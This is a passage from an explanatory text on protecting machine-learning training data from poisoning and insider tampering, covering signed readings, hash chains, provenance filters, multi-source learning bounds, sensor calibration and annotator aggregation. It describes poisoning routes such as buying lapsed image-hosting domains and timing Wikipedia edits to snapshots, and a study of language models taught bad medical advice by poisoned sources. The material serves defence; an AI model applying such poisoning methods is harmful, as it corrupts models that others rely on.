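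All this depends on keeping the private key secret. Some devices hold it in a separate chip that uses the key but never outputs it. Others derive it from tiny manufacturing differences in their circuits (a physical unclonable function), so they don't have to store a key that someone could copy. Trusted hardware can also send the server a signed fingerprint of the software the device is running, so the server can detect an altered program. This hardware does not stop an administrator from registering a key for a sensor that doesn't exist.

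A device with a private key can also sign its readings. The signature is a number that depends on both the key and the exact content, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed that content. Checking signatures would have exposed the insider on pipe B, whose program changed readings after they had left the sensor. The signed content should include the time and a running count. Otherwise an insider could hide a drop in pressure by resubmitting last Tuesday's reading with its valid signature. A gap in the count also shows that someone deleted a reading, although it can't restore the reading.

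For whole files, engineers use a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one character in the file changes about half of them. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged. But computing a hash takes no secret key, so an insider who can edit both the file and the stored hash can replace the hash with one that matches the altered file. The company therefore has to store the hash where people who can edit the file can't change it.

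Hashes work well against one cheap attack on public data. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and when the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put a different picture there. The NSA reports that gaining enough control to poison such a collection often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. If the compilers publish a hash of each original image, people who download the collection can discard any image that no longer matches its hash.

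Hashes don't help against one attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who inserts a falsehood just before the copying starts gets it into the official file, and the file's hash will still be correct. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

An append-only log records every change as a new entry and never overwrites an old one. To make tampering visible, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

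hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function and n is the entry's number. Editing entry 500 therefore changes every later hash. If an outside auditor noted the latest hash on Friday and it still matches the log on Monday, all of Friday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. This exposes an administrator who alters a reading and then deletes the log entry for the change. Without the auditor's copy, the administrator could recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards. Even with it, the administrator can rewrite entries added since Friday, and the check does not detect entries that were false when they were first written.

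### Limiting what one person can do

When write access is limited, only certain accounts could have changed a record. The limits prevent an annotator from altering the photographs of pipes, for example, or an inspector from editing a colleague's readings. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues recommend in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) that only authorised and trusted users be able to modify and validate training data. They also suggest randomly varying who collects data, and when and where they collect it, so that no inspector can count on supplying all the readings from one pipe.

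Inspectors can still invent their own readings. Someone also has to keep the permissions up to date. The Beijing deletion was possible because an old password still worked.

Separating recording from approval prevents the person who enters a record from also accepting it into the dataset. Approval establishes that two accounts took part, which stops one person from adding a false record alone. Whether the approver also catches false records depends on what they can see. If a doctor records two dialysis sessions that never happened, a colleague who sees only the form will probably approve it, while one who can look up the dialysis unit's schedule will find the discrepancy.

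The approver needn't check everything. Take the field worker who visits twenty sites and makes up ten more readings. If the approver picks three of the thirty at random and compares them with the van's location record, the chance of finding at least one invented reading is

1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 72%

That is for a single day, so someone who cheats regularly would soon be caught. The check fails if the two people collude or the approver clicks "accept" without looking.

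A second person should review data engineers' code before it runs. If the system ties the approval to a hash of the code, the review establishes that a named colleague approved this exact change. Without the hash, the engineer could edit the code after approval. Review stops an engineer from secretly adding the line that drops readings from pumps "under repair", but the reviewer might accept the line because leaving out those pumps sounds sensible.

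It helps to show the reviewer what the change does to the data. A note that it removes 80 of the 90 recorded bursts would be hard to overlook. Nine relabelled emails are easy to miss among 10,000, but a reviewer who sees a list of nine changes, all to emails from Hartwell, has reason to ask why.

### A valid signature on a wrong reading

Suppose the true pressure in a pipe is 5.0 bar, the sensor signs its readings, and the database ends up containing 5.5.

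| How the wrong value arose | Value signed | Value stored | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider edits the stored reading | 5.0 | 5.5 | Fails |
| An insider changes the sensor's calibration setting before it signs | 5.5 | 5.5 | Passes |
| The sensor has aged and reads too high | 5.5 | 5.5 | Passes |

The check catches the edit because the signature is for 5.0. It misses the changed setting and the aged sensor because in both cases the device signed 5.5. An inspector who types an invented 5.5 into a form that signs its entries also gets a valid signature. Signatures, hashes and logs can show where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true.

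Signing data at the sensor makes an insider's job harder. If forty employees can write to the database but only three technicians can open the sensors, a valid signature on a false reading narrows the search for its cause to those three people and the device itself, unless someone has copied the key. An insider also has to interfere before the sensor signs the data, which usually means tampering with one device at a time.

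A failed signature check doesn't prove tampering. A program that converts pressure readings from bar to kilopascals changes the content, so the original signature no longer matches. The company can solve this by keeping the signed original and having each person or program that changes the data sign the new version.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

In their guidance on AI data security, the NSA and its partner agencies recommend that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. A signed, append-only ledger should record the changes so that no one person can alter the data undetected. A cropped photograph, for example, goes into the database as a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abandon the run and audit the whole database.

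These measures would expose most edits that an administrator or engineer makes after collection, but they do little about readings that were false from the start. The guidance notes the same limit for content credentials, which attach a signed history to a media file, since the history alone does not establish that the content is true.

The guidance also advises dataset buyers to consider requiring a certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. A supplier who has never looked for such material can honestly sign one, so the certificate gives only weak assurance. Another recommendation is to add clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poison. Experiments by Souly and colleagues later in 2025 make this look doubtful as a defence against backdoors.

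### Using provenance to find poisoned data

A single poisoned example may look harmless, but an attacker who controls two sensors out of twelve can poison only the data from those two. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that uses this fact. The filter groups the training data by a feature of its origin, such as the device, software version or user account. For each group, it trains one model with the group's data and one without it, then tests both on trusted examples. If the model trained without the group does better, the filter removes the group.

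Reject On Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues tried on spam filters, does much the same with individual examples. Judging whole groups makes the damage easier to detect and needs far fewer training runs. Twelve sensors require about twelve comparisons, instead of at least one training run per reading.

The researchers simulated devices that sent either only clean examples or only poisoned ones. With 50 examples from each device, the accuracy of the resulting models was as follows, where 50% is no better than guessing:

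| Devices compromised | No defence | Reject On Negative Impact (improved version) | Provenance filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

With 50 examples per device, the filter helped most when a large share of the devices were compromised. When 10% were compromised, it did slight harm, probably because it removed some honest devices and their good examples. With 100 examples per device, the filter no longer helped once half the devices were compromised, and it isn't clear why it did so well at that level with 50.

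The filter's need for trusted examples is a more serious weakness. In a test with 1,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned, the filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and 280 to come close to removing all the poison. In another test, on handwritten digits with only 120 training examples, the filter helped when it had 90 trusted examples and came close to its best possible result with 150. A builder with 150 trusted examples could simply train on those, but the researchers did not compare the filter with that option.

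Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version that needs no trusted examples. It sets aside half of each group's data for testing, but when it judges a group, it leaves that group out of the test data. They illustrated why with 200 honest and 30 poisoned examples. When they removed the poison from the training data only, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained poison from the same source. When they removed that source from the test data too, accuracy rose to 93%. Without provenance, nobody would know which test examples to leave out. This version may be more useful, but the researchers did not evaluate it beyond the illustration.

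Both versions are designed to detect groups that lower overall accuracy, so they would probably miss a backdoor. They would probably also keep the work of an annotator who mislabels one photograph in twenty, since the other nineteen are useful. They may remove an aged sensor's data just as they would a tampered sensor's. This can improve the model but doesn't reveal the cause.

The method does not always need special hardware. The builder of a spam filter could group "Not spam" clicks by account, because the service records which account each click came from. But if a spammer uses 2,000 fake accounts, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so the method might keep them all. Grouping the accounts by network address or by the date they were opened might work better. Baracaldo and colleagues left colluding sources to future research.

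### Standards and law

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes threats and defences but does not impose requirements. The March 2025 edition, with minor corrections, was still current in December 2026. One defence it suggests against poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is to protect an already cleaned dataset with provenance and integrity checks, whereas Baracaldo and colleagues use provenance to clean the data.

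NIST also describes a risk in industrial plants, where engineers often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. This lets an attacker imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training so that a later attack looks normal. Signed readings would expose false signals inserted on the way to the detector, but not those from a sensor the attacker already controls.

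The international ISO/IEC 5259 standards deal with data quality more broadly. Part 1 covers terminology and Part 2 covers measures of quality. The European standards bodies adopted both in May 2025. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets requirements for managing quality but leaves the detailed process and metrics to each organisation. Part 4, also from 2024, includes guidance on labelling. Part 5 (ISO/IEC, 2025) provides a framework for the people who direct and oversee this work. VDE, a German engineering association, links the series to the data rules in the EU's AI Act, but following the standards does not in itself prove compliance with the Act.

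The AI Act is binding, but its data-quality and cybersecurity rules cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

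Ordinary spam filters generally fall outside the high-risk category, but a model that predicts burst pipes might be included because Annex III covers safety components in water supply. The 2026 regulation narrows "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so a model used only to schedule repairs more cheaply would probably not count.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data and for dealing with its origin. Datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, omits the words "to the best extent possible". Article 10 does not require signatures or append-only logs.

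Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which seems to include ageing sensors. Its cybersecurity rule covers insiders less clearly, because it refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and an employee who changes labels through their own account is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. But the same paragraph calls for measures against manipulation of the training data without specifying who does it, so the rule could be read as including or excluding insiders. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on both subjects.

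Controls on data collection could count towards compliance with the cybersecurity requirement. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that providers may be able to meet it partly through measures outside the model, but warned that this might not be enough for some systems based on emerging technologies.

### What the controls cost

The joint guidance contains little about the drawbacks of these measures. Restricting write access and computing hashes require few resources, but detailed provenance can reduce the privacy of the people who supply data. If every recording in a speech collection carries a device number, anyone with access to those numbers can link all the clips from one contributor. Contributors may also ask for their recordings to be deleted, which an append-only log is designed to prevent.

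One compromise is to store the recordings separately and put only their hashes in the log, so that a recording can be deleted without breaking the chain. A hash alone doesn't protect a short answer, because anyone can compute the hashes of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The system can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the record.

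Tracking inspectors' locations throughout the day can expose invented readings, but it also reduces employees' privacy by recording where they go on their breaks. Recording the location only when an inspector enters a reading gives the approver nearly the same evidence with much less surveillance.

Signing keys need constant attention. If someone copies a sensor's private key in March and the company finds out in June, three months of validly signed readings become doubtful. Routine faults are probably a greater nuisance. Suppose 1,000 sensors each send a reading every 15 minutes, and expired certificates or wrong clocks make 0.1% of the honest readings fail the check. That is 96 false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop investigating them.

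Many old sensors can't sign their readings because they lack the necessary chip or battery power. A nearby gateway, a small computer that forwards the readings, can sign them instead. The signature shows only what the gateway received, so someone could still alter a reading on the cable between the sensor and the gateway.

A company would usually do better to keep unsigned readings, mark them as unsigned and check them against other sources. Rejecting them all would be simpler, but, like discarding readings from ageing sensors, it would probably leave gaps in the data on the oldest pipes, which may be the most likely to burst.

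## Comparing sources and calibrating devices

A valid signature shows where a reading came from, but not whether it is right. To judge that, a builder can compare the source with other sources or with a known standard. Both methods require a record of which person, device or organisation supplied each item.

### Why it helps to know the source

In the earlier newsletter example, an adversary who controlled 100 of 2,000 training emails made it impossible to tell whether the newsletter was spam. Suppose the 2,000 emails come from 20 offices, 100 from each, and one office is corrupt. Each honest office sends about 95 receipts and 5 newsletters marked ham, while the corrupt one sends 100 newsletters marked spam. Merging the emails gives about 100 newsletters with each label, as before. Sorting them by office shows that one office's emails are very different from those of the other nineteen.

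The corrupt office could avoid detection by sending 95 receipts and only 5 false newsletters. But the training set would then contain about 100 correct newsletter labels and 5 wrong ones, so the attack would fail.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. If fewer than half the sources are corrupt and each source supplies enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the error of the best candidate rule, even if the corrupt sources collude and send arbitrary data. With a single corrupted dataset, more data cannot remove the error floor.

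The theorem assumes that all honest sources share one distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and the same relation between inputs and labels. Real offices rarely meet this assumption because they receive different mail.

The proof uses a measure called discrepancy. For two datasets, it is the largest difference in error rate that any candidate rule shows between them. The rule "newsletters are ham" is wrong on none of an honest office's emails and on all 100 from the openly corrupt office, so their discrepancy is 1. The learner then works in three steps:

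1. Measure the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep each source that is within a small threshold of at least half the others.
3. Train on everything that remains.

Honest sources pass because, with enough data, every rule has nearly the same error rate on all of them. A corrupt source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, since the other corrupt sources are too few to make up half. Every rule then performs almost the same on the corrupt source's data as on honest data, so keeping that source does little harm.

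More data per source allows a stricter threshold. The office that sends only 5 false newsletters has a discrepancy of about 0.05 from the honest ones. With 100 emails per office, the share of newsletters at two honest offices typically differs by about 0.03 by chance, so a discrepancy of 0.05 hardly stands out. With 10,000 emails per office, the chance difference is only about 0.003, so the same discrepancy is easy to detect.

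If k honest sources supply m examples each and a fraction c of all sources is corrupt, the learner's error exceeds the best possible by at most roughly

1/√(k × m) + c/√m

This leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so the results are useful only for comparison:

| Sources | Examples from each | 1/√(k × m) | c/√m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, one corrupt | 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.0032 | 0.0137 |
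| 100, ten corrupt | 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 0.0065 |
| 10, one corrupt | 10,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0010 | 0.0043 |

Collecting ten times as much data from each source gives a better guarantee than using ten times as many sources, although both give 100,000 examples. Adding sources leaves c/√m unchanged as long as the same fraction is corrupt. An honest source working alone with 1,000 examples would have a total of about 0.032, so it gains from pooling data even with a corrupt partner.

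Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that some excess error is unavoidable. In the worst case, any learner has more than a 1 in 20 chance of an excess error above c/(8m), however many sources there are. This lower bound is far below the upper bound in the table, so the true excess error from corrupt sources lies somewhere between them. If each source supplies only one example, knowing which source an example came from doesn't help.

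A learner loses the guarantee if it merges the sources' data and ignores which source each example came from. If a tenth of the sources are corrupt, its chance of an error above 1.4% can exceed 1 in 20, even if a perfect rule exists and each source supplies millions of examples.

### Weighting sources by reference data

The 2020 theorem does not account for computing time, and comparing every candidate rule on every pair of sources could take far too long. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) describes a more practical method, which compares each source with a small set of reference data that the builder has verified separately. This method can work even if most sources are corrupt.

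The method chooses a weight wᵢ for each source, with the weights adding up to 1, to make this score as small as possible:

score = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ + λ × √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is source i's discrepancy from the reference data and mᵢ is its number of examples. The dᵢ term favours sources that resemble the reference data. The square-root term favours spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces the effect of chance. The setting λ balances the two terms, and the builder chooses it by testing different values on the reference data.

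For three sources with 1,000 examples each and λ = 1, the scores are:

| Discrepancies | Equal weights | Third source dropped | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.185 | 0.072 | 0.072, with nothing for the third |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.0716 | 0.0724 | 0.0710, with 21% for the third |

A discrepancy of 0.40 clearly justifies dropping the third source. At 0.06, the source's extra data helps slightly more than the mismatch hurts. The method drops the third source completely once its discrepancy exceeds that of the others by about 0.022. With 100,000 examples per source, that limit would be only 0.002, because the remaining sources would already provide plenty of data.

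To estimate a discrepancy for a yes-or-no task, the researchers flip all the labels in one dataset and train a classifier on both datasets together. If the classifier does well on both, the original datasets contradict each other.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method by training models to predict whether Amazon reviews of 957 products were positive. For each product, they used 100 of its own reviews as reference data and 100 reviews of every other product as sources. The weighted method was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 30.1% for training on the reference data alone and 31.2% for merging everything. The gain was small, but data about other products helped only with suitable weights.

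They also divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as reference data and damaged some of the others. The damage included wrong labels, blur, dead pixels and swapped colours, to cover both faults that people cause and faults like those of a worn camera. The task was to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black.

With 50 of the 59 sources damaged, the method clearly beat merging everything in 468 of 510 combinations of attribute and damage, and clearly beat the reference data alone in 442. It was never clearly worse than either. With all 59 damaged, it did no better than the reference data alone, which is the most anyone could expect. These results are good evidence that the method protects against faulty sources, but none of the damage came from an adversary who knew the method and tried to evade it.

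### Calibrating devices

Calibration compares a device with a known standard and corrects its readings. For a sensor that follows the earlier formula, reading = g × input + b, two known inputs are enough to find g and b. If a pressure sensor shows 2.3 when a technician applies 2 bar and 7.7 at 8 bar, the sensitivity g is (7.7 − 2.3)/(8 − 2) = 0.9 and the offset b is 0.5. Software can then correct each reading to (reading − 0.5)/0.9.

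A test at 5 bar alone would have missed the fault, because this sensor reads exactly 5.0 at that pressure. The sensor would still read too high when a burst pipe lowered the pressure.

*Agile Climate-Sensor Design and Calibration Algorithms Using Machine Learning* (2025) points out that sending each drifting sensor back to the laboratory for recalibration requires a dedicated team and doesn't scale to large or remote networks. The owner could instead place an accurate reference sensor beside every cheap one, but would then have to buy a reference sensor for each site.

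In *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to use fewer reference sensors. They recorded six months of readings from low-cost and reference sensors at five locations. Their correction model performed well in all their tests, which covered new locations, long-term drift and sudden changes. However, six months is a short time for studying ageing, since the best-known gas-sensor dataset covers 36 months.

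Another option is to compare neighbouring devices. Yin, Gersey and Zhang (2025), in *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data*, combined data from nearby air-quality sensors so that the correction relied less on any single one. This helps because averaging reduces independent errors. If ten pressure sensors measure the same pipe and their offsets vary independently by about 0.5 bar, the average of any nine is typically off by about 0.17 bar. A sensor that differs from the average of the other nine by 1 bar is therefore probably the one at fault.

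Comparing nearby devices works only if they measure nearly the same thing. Two air sensors on opposite sides of a busy road can disagree because the air differs, and correcting one to match the other would add an error.

Owners can also choose more carefully which devices to calibrate. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes a system that models how each sensor's response changes and schedules its calibration according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. This scheduling reduced the network's mean squared error by 11.4% beyond the reduction from drift correction, which is equivalent to a fall of only about 6% in the typical error.

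### Checking and comparing annotators

Some of the test questions that builders hide among annotators' ordinary tasks work better than others. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a good one has a clear answer and looks like the ordinary tasks.

In one study, 90 annotators chose the better of two chatbot answers. Some test questions were ordinary-looking pairs with an obvious winner, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking questions were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

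Another weakness of obvious checks is that chatbots can now pass them, so a pass doesn't show that a person did the work. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two language models passed a simple attention check that only 24% of paid online workers passed.

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred test questions. An annotator who mislabels 5% of items at random has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right on a 20-question test, but only a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 right on a 100-question test. If each ordinary item goes to only one person, two annotators can identify the test questions by comparing their lists and finding the items they share. Giving each ordinary item to several people makes this harder.

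Repeated labelling also lets a builder measure agreement. The simple percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of pipe photographs as "cracked", they agree 90.5% of the time without looking at the pictures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, 90.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0, and 95% gives only 0.47. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, shows why it helps to combine kappa with test questions. One annotator passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on one question, so the researchers excluded this annotator, who was evidently paying attention but judging the comments differently.

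To turn several labels into one, the simplest method is majority vote, which Common Voice uses in a modified form. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compared it with expert-confirmed answers for six datasets:

| Task | Average labels per item | Average annotator's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar animals apart | 5.0 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
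| Naming music genres | 4.2 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 10.0 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Rating film reviews | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| Naming objects in small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51.4 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Naming objects in small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3.0 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

Voting helped in five of the six cases, by 4 to 15 percentage points. It did worse than the average annotator on music, probably because a few busy annotators supplied many of the labels. Those annotators have more influence on the vote than on the average, which counts every annotator equally.

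The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, takes differences in reliability into account. It usually starts from the majority vote and repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

1. Treat the current answers as correct and estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.

For example, Anna labels 95% of pipe photographs correctly, while Ben and Carl each manage 60%. "Cracked" and "sound" are equally common, and all three annotators are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Anna marks a photograph "cracked" and the other two mark it "sound". Majority vote gives "sound", but the odds in favour of "cracked" are

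(0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² = 8.4 to 1

The correct method therefore chooses "cracked" with 89% confidence. Over many photographs, majority vote would be right 81.6% of the time, less often than Anna alone.

We can calculate these error rates without known answers, from how often each pair of annotators agrees. If the three make their mistakes independently, Anna agrees with each of the others 59% of the time, while Ben and Carl agree with each other 52% of the time. For each pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals (2p − 1) × (2q − 1), where p and q are the two people's accuracies. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 95% for Anna and 60% for both Ben and Carl, assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong.

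In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene recovered the right label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotator was hostile. The simulated annotators voted independently, which suits the method. On the six real datasets, Wullschleger and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene did especially well on the dataset of similar animals, where people tend to confuse particular species.

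In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that Dawid–Skene was overconfident and majority vote underconfident across 39 datasets labelled by people. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid–Skene and 12.0 for majority vote. Using known answers to adjust the confidence reduced the Dawid–Skene gap to 5.9 points. Without that adjustment, a builder who keeps only labels with 95% confidence may keep many more mistakes than expected.

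### Sources that make the same mistakes

Most of these comparisons assume that sources fail independently. If Ben and Carl both paste answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, they always agree with each other and still agree with Anna 59% of the time. The same equations now give an estimated accuracy of 100% for Ben and Carl and 59% for Anna, so the method would adopt the chatbot's answers and rank Anna, the most accurate annotator, last.

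Colluding insiders can produce the same pattern on purpose. The 2020 theorem holds under collusion only if fewer than half the sources are corrupt. An insider who controls 11 of 20 accounts or device keys can make the nine honest sources look like outliers.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models by training a separate model on each source's data, then training a new model on answers that the separate models jointly supported. All four sources had training data for the same useful task, identifying the purpose of a user's request, and up to three also contained bad medical advice. When all four models had to support a change, the new model gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of its answers to medical questions, even with three bad sources.

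Narang and colleagues write that "agreement measures support, not correctness". When support from three models was enough, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad source to 13 with two and 36 with three. Requiring all four to agree also has a drawback, because in another test it removed a harmless habit that only three of the four sources had taught.

Devices from one batch can age in the same way. If ageing makes all ten pressure sensors on a pipe read 0.4 bar too high, their average is also 0.4 bar too high, and comparing them does not reveal the error. Calibrating one sensor against a standard reveals it, and the technician can then correct the other nine using their measured differences from the calibrated one. Using sensors of different makes and ages makes a shared error less likely.

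Comparing sources also will not reveal that a data engineer's program added 0.4 bar to every reading after collection, because the sensors' readings still agree with one another.

### When the reference data is wrong

Reference data protects against a corrupt majority of sources, but an insider can defeat this protection by altering a small dataset. In the example with three sources, someone could replace the reference data with examples that resemble the corrupt third source. If that source's discrepancy becomes 0.05 and the discrepancy of each of the other two becomes 0.40, the weighting method gives the corrupt source all the weight. Testing λ on the same reference data would not expose the replacement, because the resulting model would perform well on that data.

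Random mistakes in the reference data do less harm than systematic ones, because they increase the discrepancy of all honest sources by about the same amount. A systematic error passes to everything the builder checks against the data. If a laboratory gauge reads 0.3 bar too high, every sensor a technician calibrates with it will also read 0.3 bar too high, and comparing the sensors with one another will not reveal the error.

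It is worth having two people or instruments produce reference data separately and investigating any difference between their results. This is affordable because a reference set is small. The builder should also limit who can change the set and update it when the conditions it describes change, because old reference data would make sources with current data look wrong.

### When an honest source differs

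A source can also stand out because it covers cases that the others lack. If one of twenty speech suppliers records only people with Glaswegian accents, its transcripts may all be correct, but a recogniser will probably make more errors on its recordings. The supplier then has a high discrepancy from the other nineteen and from any reference data without Glaswegian speakers. Dropping it would remove the recordings that are most useful for training the recogniser on that accent.

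Annotation has the same problem. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of annotators' ability may be biased against people who hold valid minority views. The TikTok annotator's low kappa alone does not show whether the annotator was careless or had a defensible view of what counts as hostile.

Differences between honest sources make corruption harder to handle. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Qiao about sources that receive different inputs but agree on how to label them. When some sources are corrupt, a learner can still find a good rule for each honest source but cannot reliably find one rule that suits them all.

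*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) examines methods that pull each source's model towards a common centre or remove sources that look like outliers. In its simplified setting, the worst-case damage from corrupt sources grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and with 100 parameters it is about ten times the lowest level that theory allows. The paper's own method fits a separate model for each source and avoids most of this extra damage.

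A builder should investigate a source with a high discrepancy before dropping it. Someone who knows the Glaswegian accent could transcribe a random 50 of the supplier's recordings without seeing the existing transcripts. If all 50 match, the supplier's error rate is probably below 6%. In that case, the builder should keep the recordings and add some to the reference data.

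## Screening data before training

A reliable supplier can still send some bad items, so model builders also screen the data shortly before training. The simplest screening programs check each item against fixed rules, such as rejecting any negative pressure. Others look for items or batches that differ from the rest, or train a small model with and without an item to measure how much that item harms the model.

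### Rules on format and range

A water company might require every reading to have a sensor number, a time and a pressure between 0 and 10 bar. Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of fields takes a long time. Google's free tool TensorFlow Data Validation can generate a draft set of rules, called a schema, from an existing dataset. TensorFlow's guide describes the draft as "best-effort" and says users should review it. If no pump was under repair when the company collected its first batch, the draft may omit "under repair" from the permitted pump states, and the tool would then flag valid records of pumps under repair.

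Suppose engineers flag any pressure reading above 10 bar before training. If a software update makes 200 sensors report in kilopascals, a reading of 5.0 becomes 500 and exceeds the limit, so the engineers can fix the units. But the check accepts 5.5 bar from an ageing sensor on a pipe at 5.0 bar, and 5.2 bar from an inspector who never visited the site. A tighter limit would catch some of these errors, but it would also reject real pressure surges, which a model for burst pipes needs.

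Training data and live data can both obey the schema but still differ. For example, the program that prepares a spam filter's training data might convert senders' domains to lower case, while the live filter keeps the capitals. The model would then recognise "hartwell.com" but not "Hartwell.com". TensorFlow Data Validation can compare the two datasets and report such differences, known as training-serving skew. The comparison would not reveal an error present in both datasets, such as ageing that has shifted every sensor's readings by 0.5 bar.

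*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input can cancel out any gain in speed or accuracy from a better algorithm. Validation checks are therefore worth running routinely, since they need few resources and the faults they catch can affect thousands of records at once.

### Unusual items and batches

An outlier filter discards items that lie far from the others. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested several such filters on 4,100 emails, recording only which of 54 terms each email contained. They trained a spam filter on 200 emails and set aside another 200 that they trusted.

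One of their outlier filters measures the distance from a new email to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted emails with the same label. The distance grows with the number of terms on which two emails differ. The filter discards the new email if its distance exceeds a limit that 99% of the trusted emails meet. The researchers also tried it on images of handwritten digits:

| Test | Error with clean data | Error with 20% bad data | Error after filtering |
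|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, with examples designed to do the most harm | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, with examples designed to do the most harm | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spam, with randomly flipped labels | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The filter removed most of the damage from the specially designed examples because they looked very different from real data. It removed less than half of the damage from flipped labels, since a real email with a wrong label looks less extreme.

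The method needs as many trusted examples as the spam filter had for training, and the provenance filter of Baracaldo and colleagues also needs many. The trusted set is another weak point. *SAGE* (2026) cites a study of five defences that compare new data with trusted examples. Their performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted examples were bad.

A batch can be unusual even if every item in it looks ordinary. If 4% of an office's emails normally mention an invoice, about 40 of 1,000 emails in a day should mention one, give or take 6. A day with 100 is worth checking, although the cause could be a wave of scams or the end of the financial year.

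### Testing an item's effect on the model

Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues tried on SpamBayes, measures the harm an email does instead of how odd it looks. For each candidate email, the program follows these steps:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing pool for training and 50 for validation, which means counting errors.
2. Train a filter on the 20 emails and count its errors on the 50.
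3. Add the candidate to the 20, train again and count the errors again.
4. Repeat this with new random draws until there are five trials, and average the change in errors.
5. Reject the candidate if it made the filter clearly worse.

The small training set makes the effect visible, because one email among 20 matters far more than one among 10,000.

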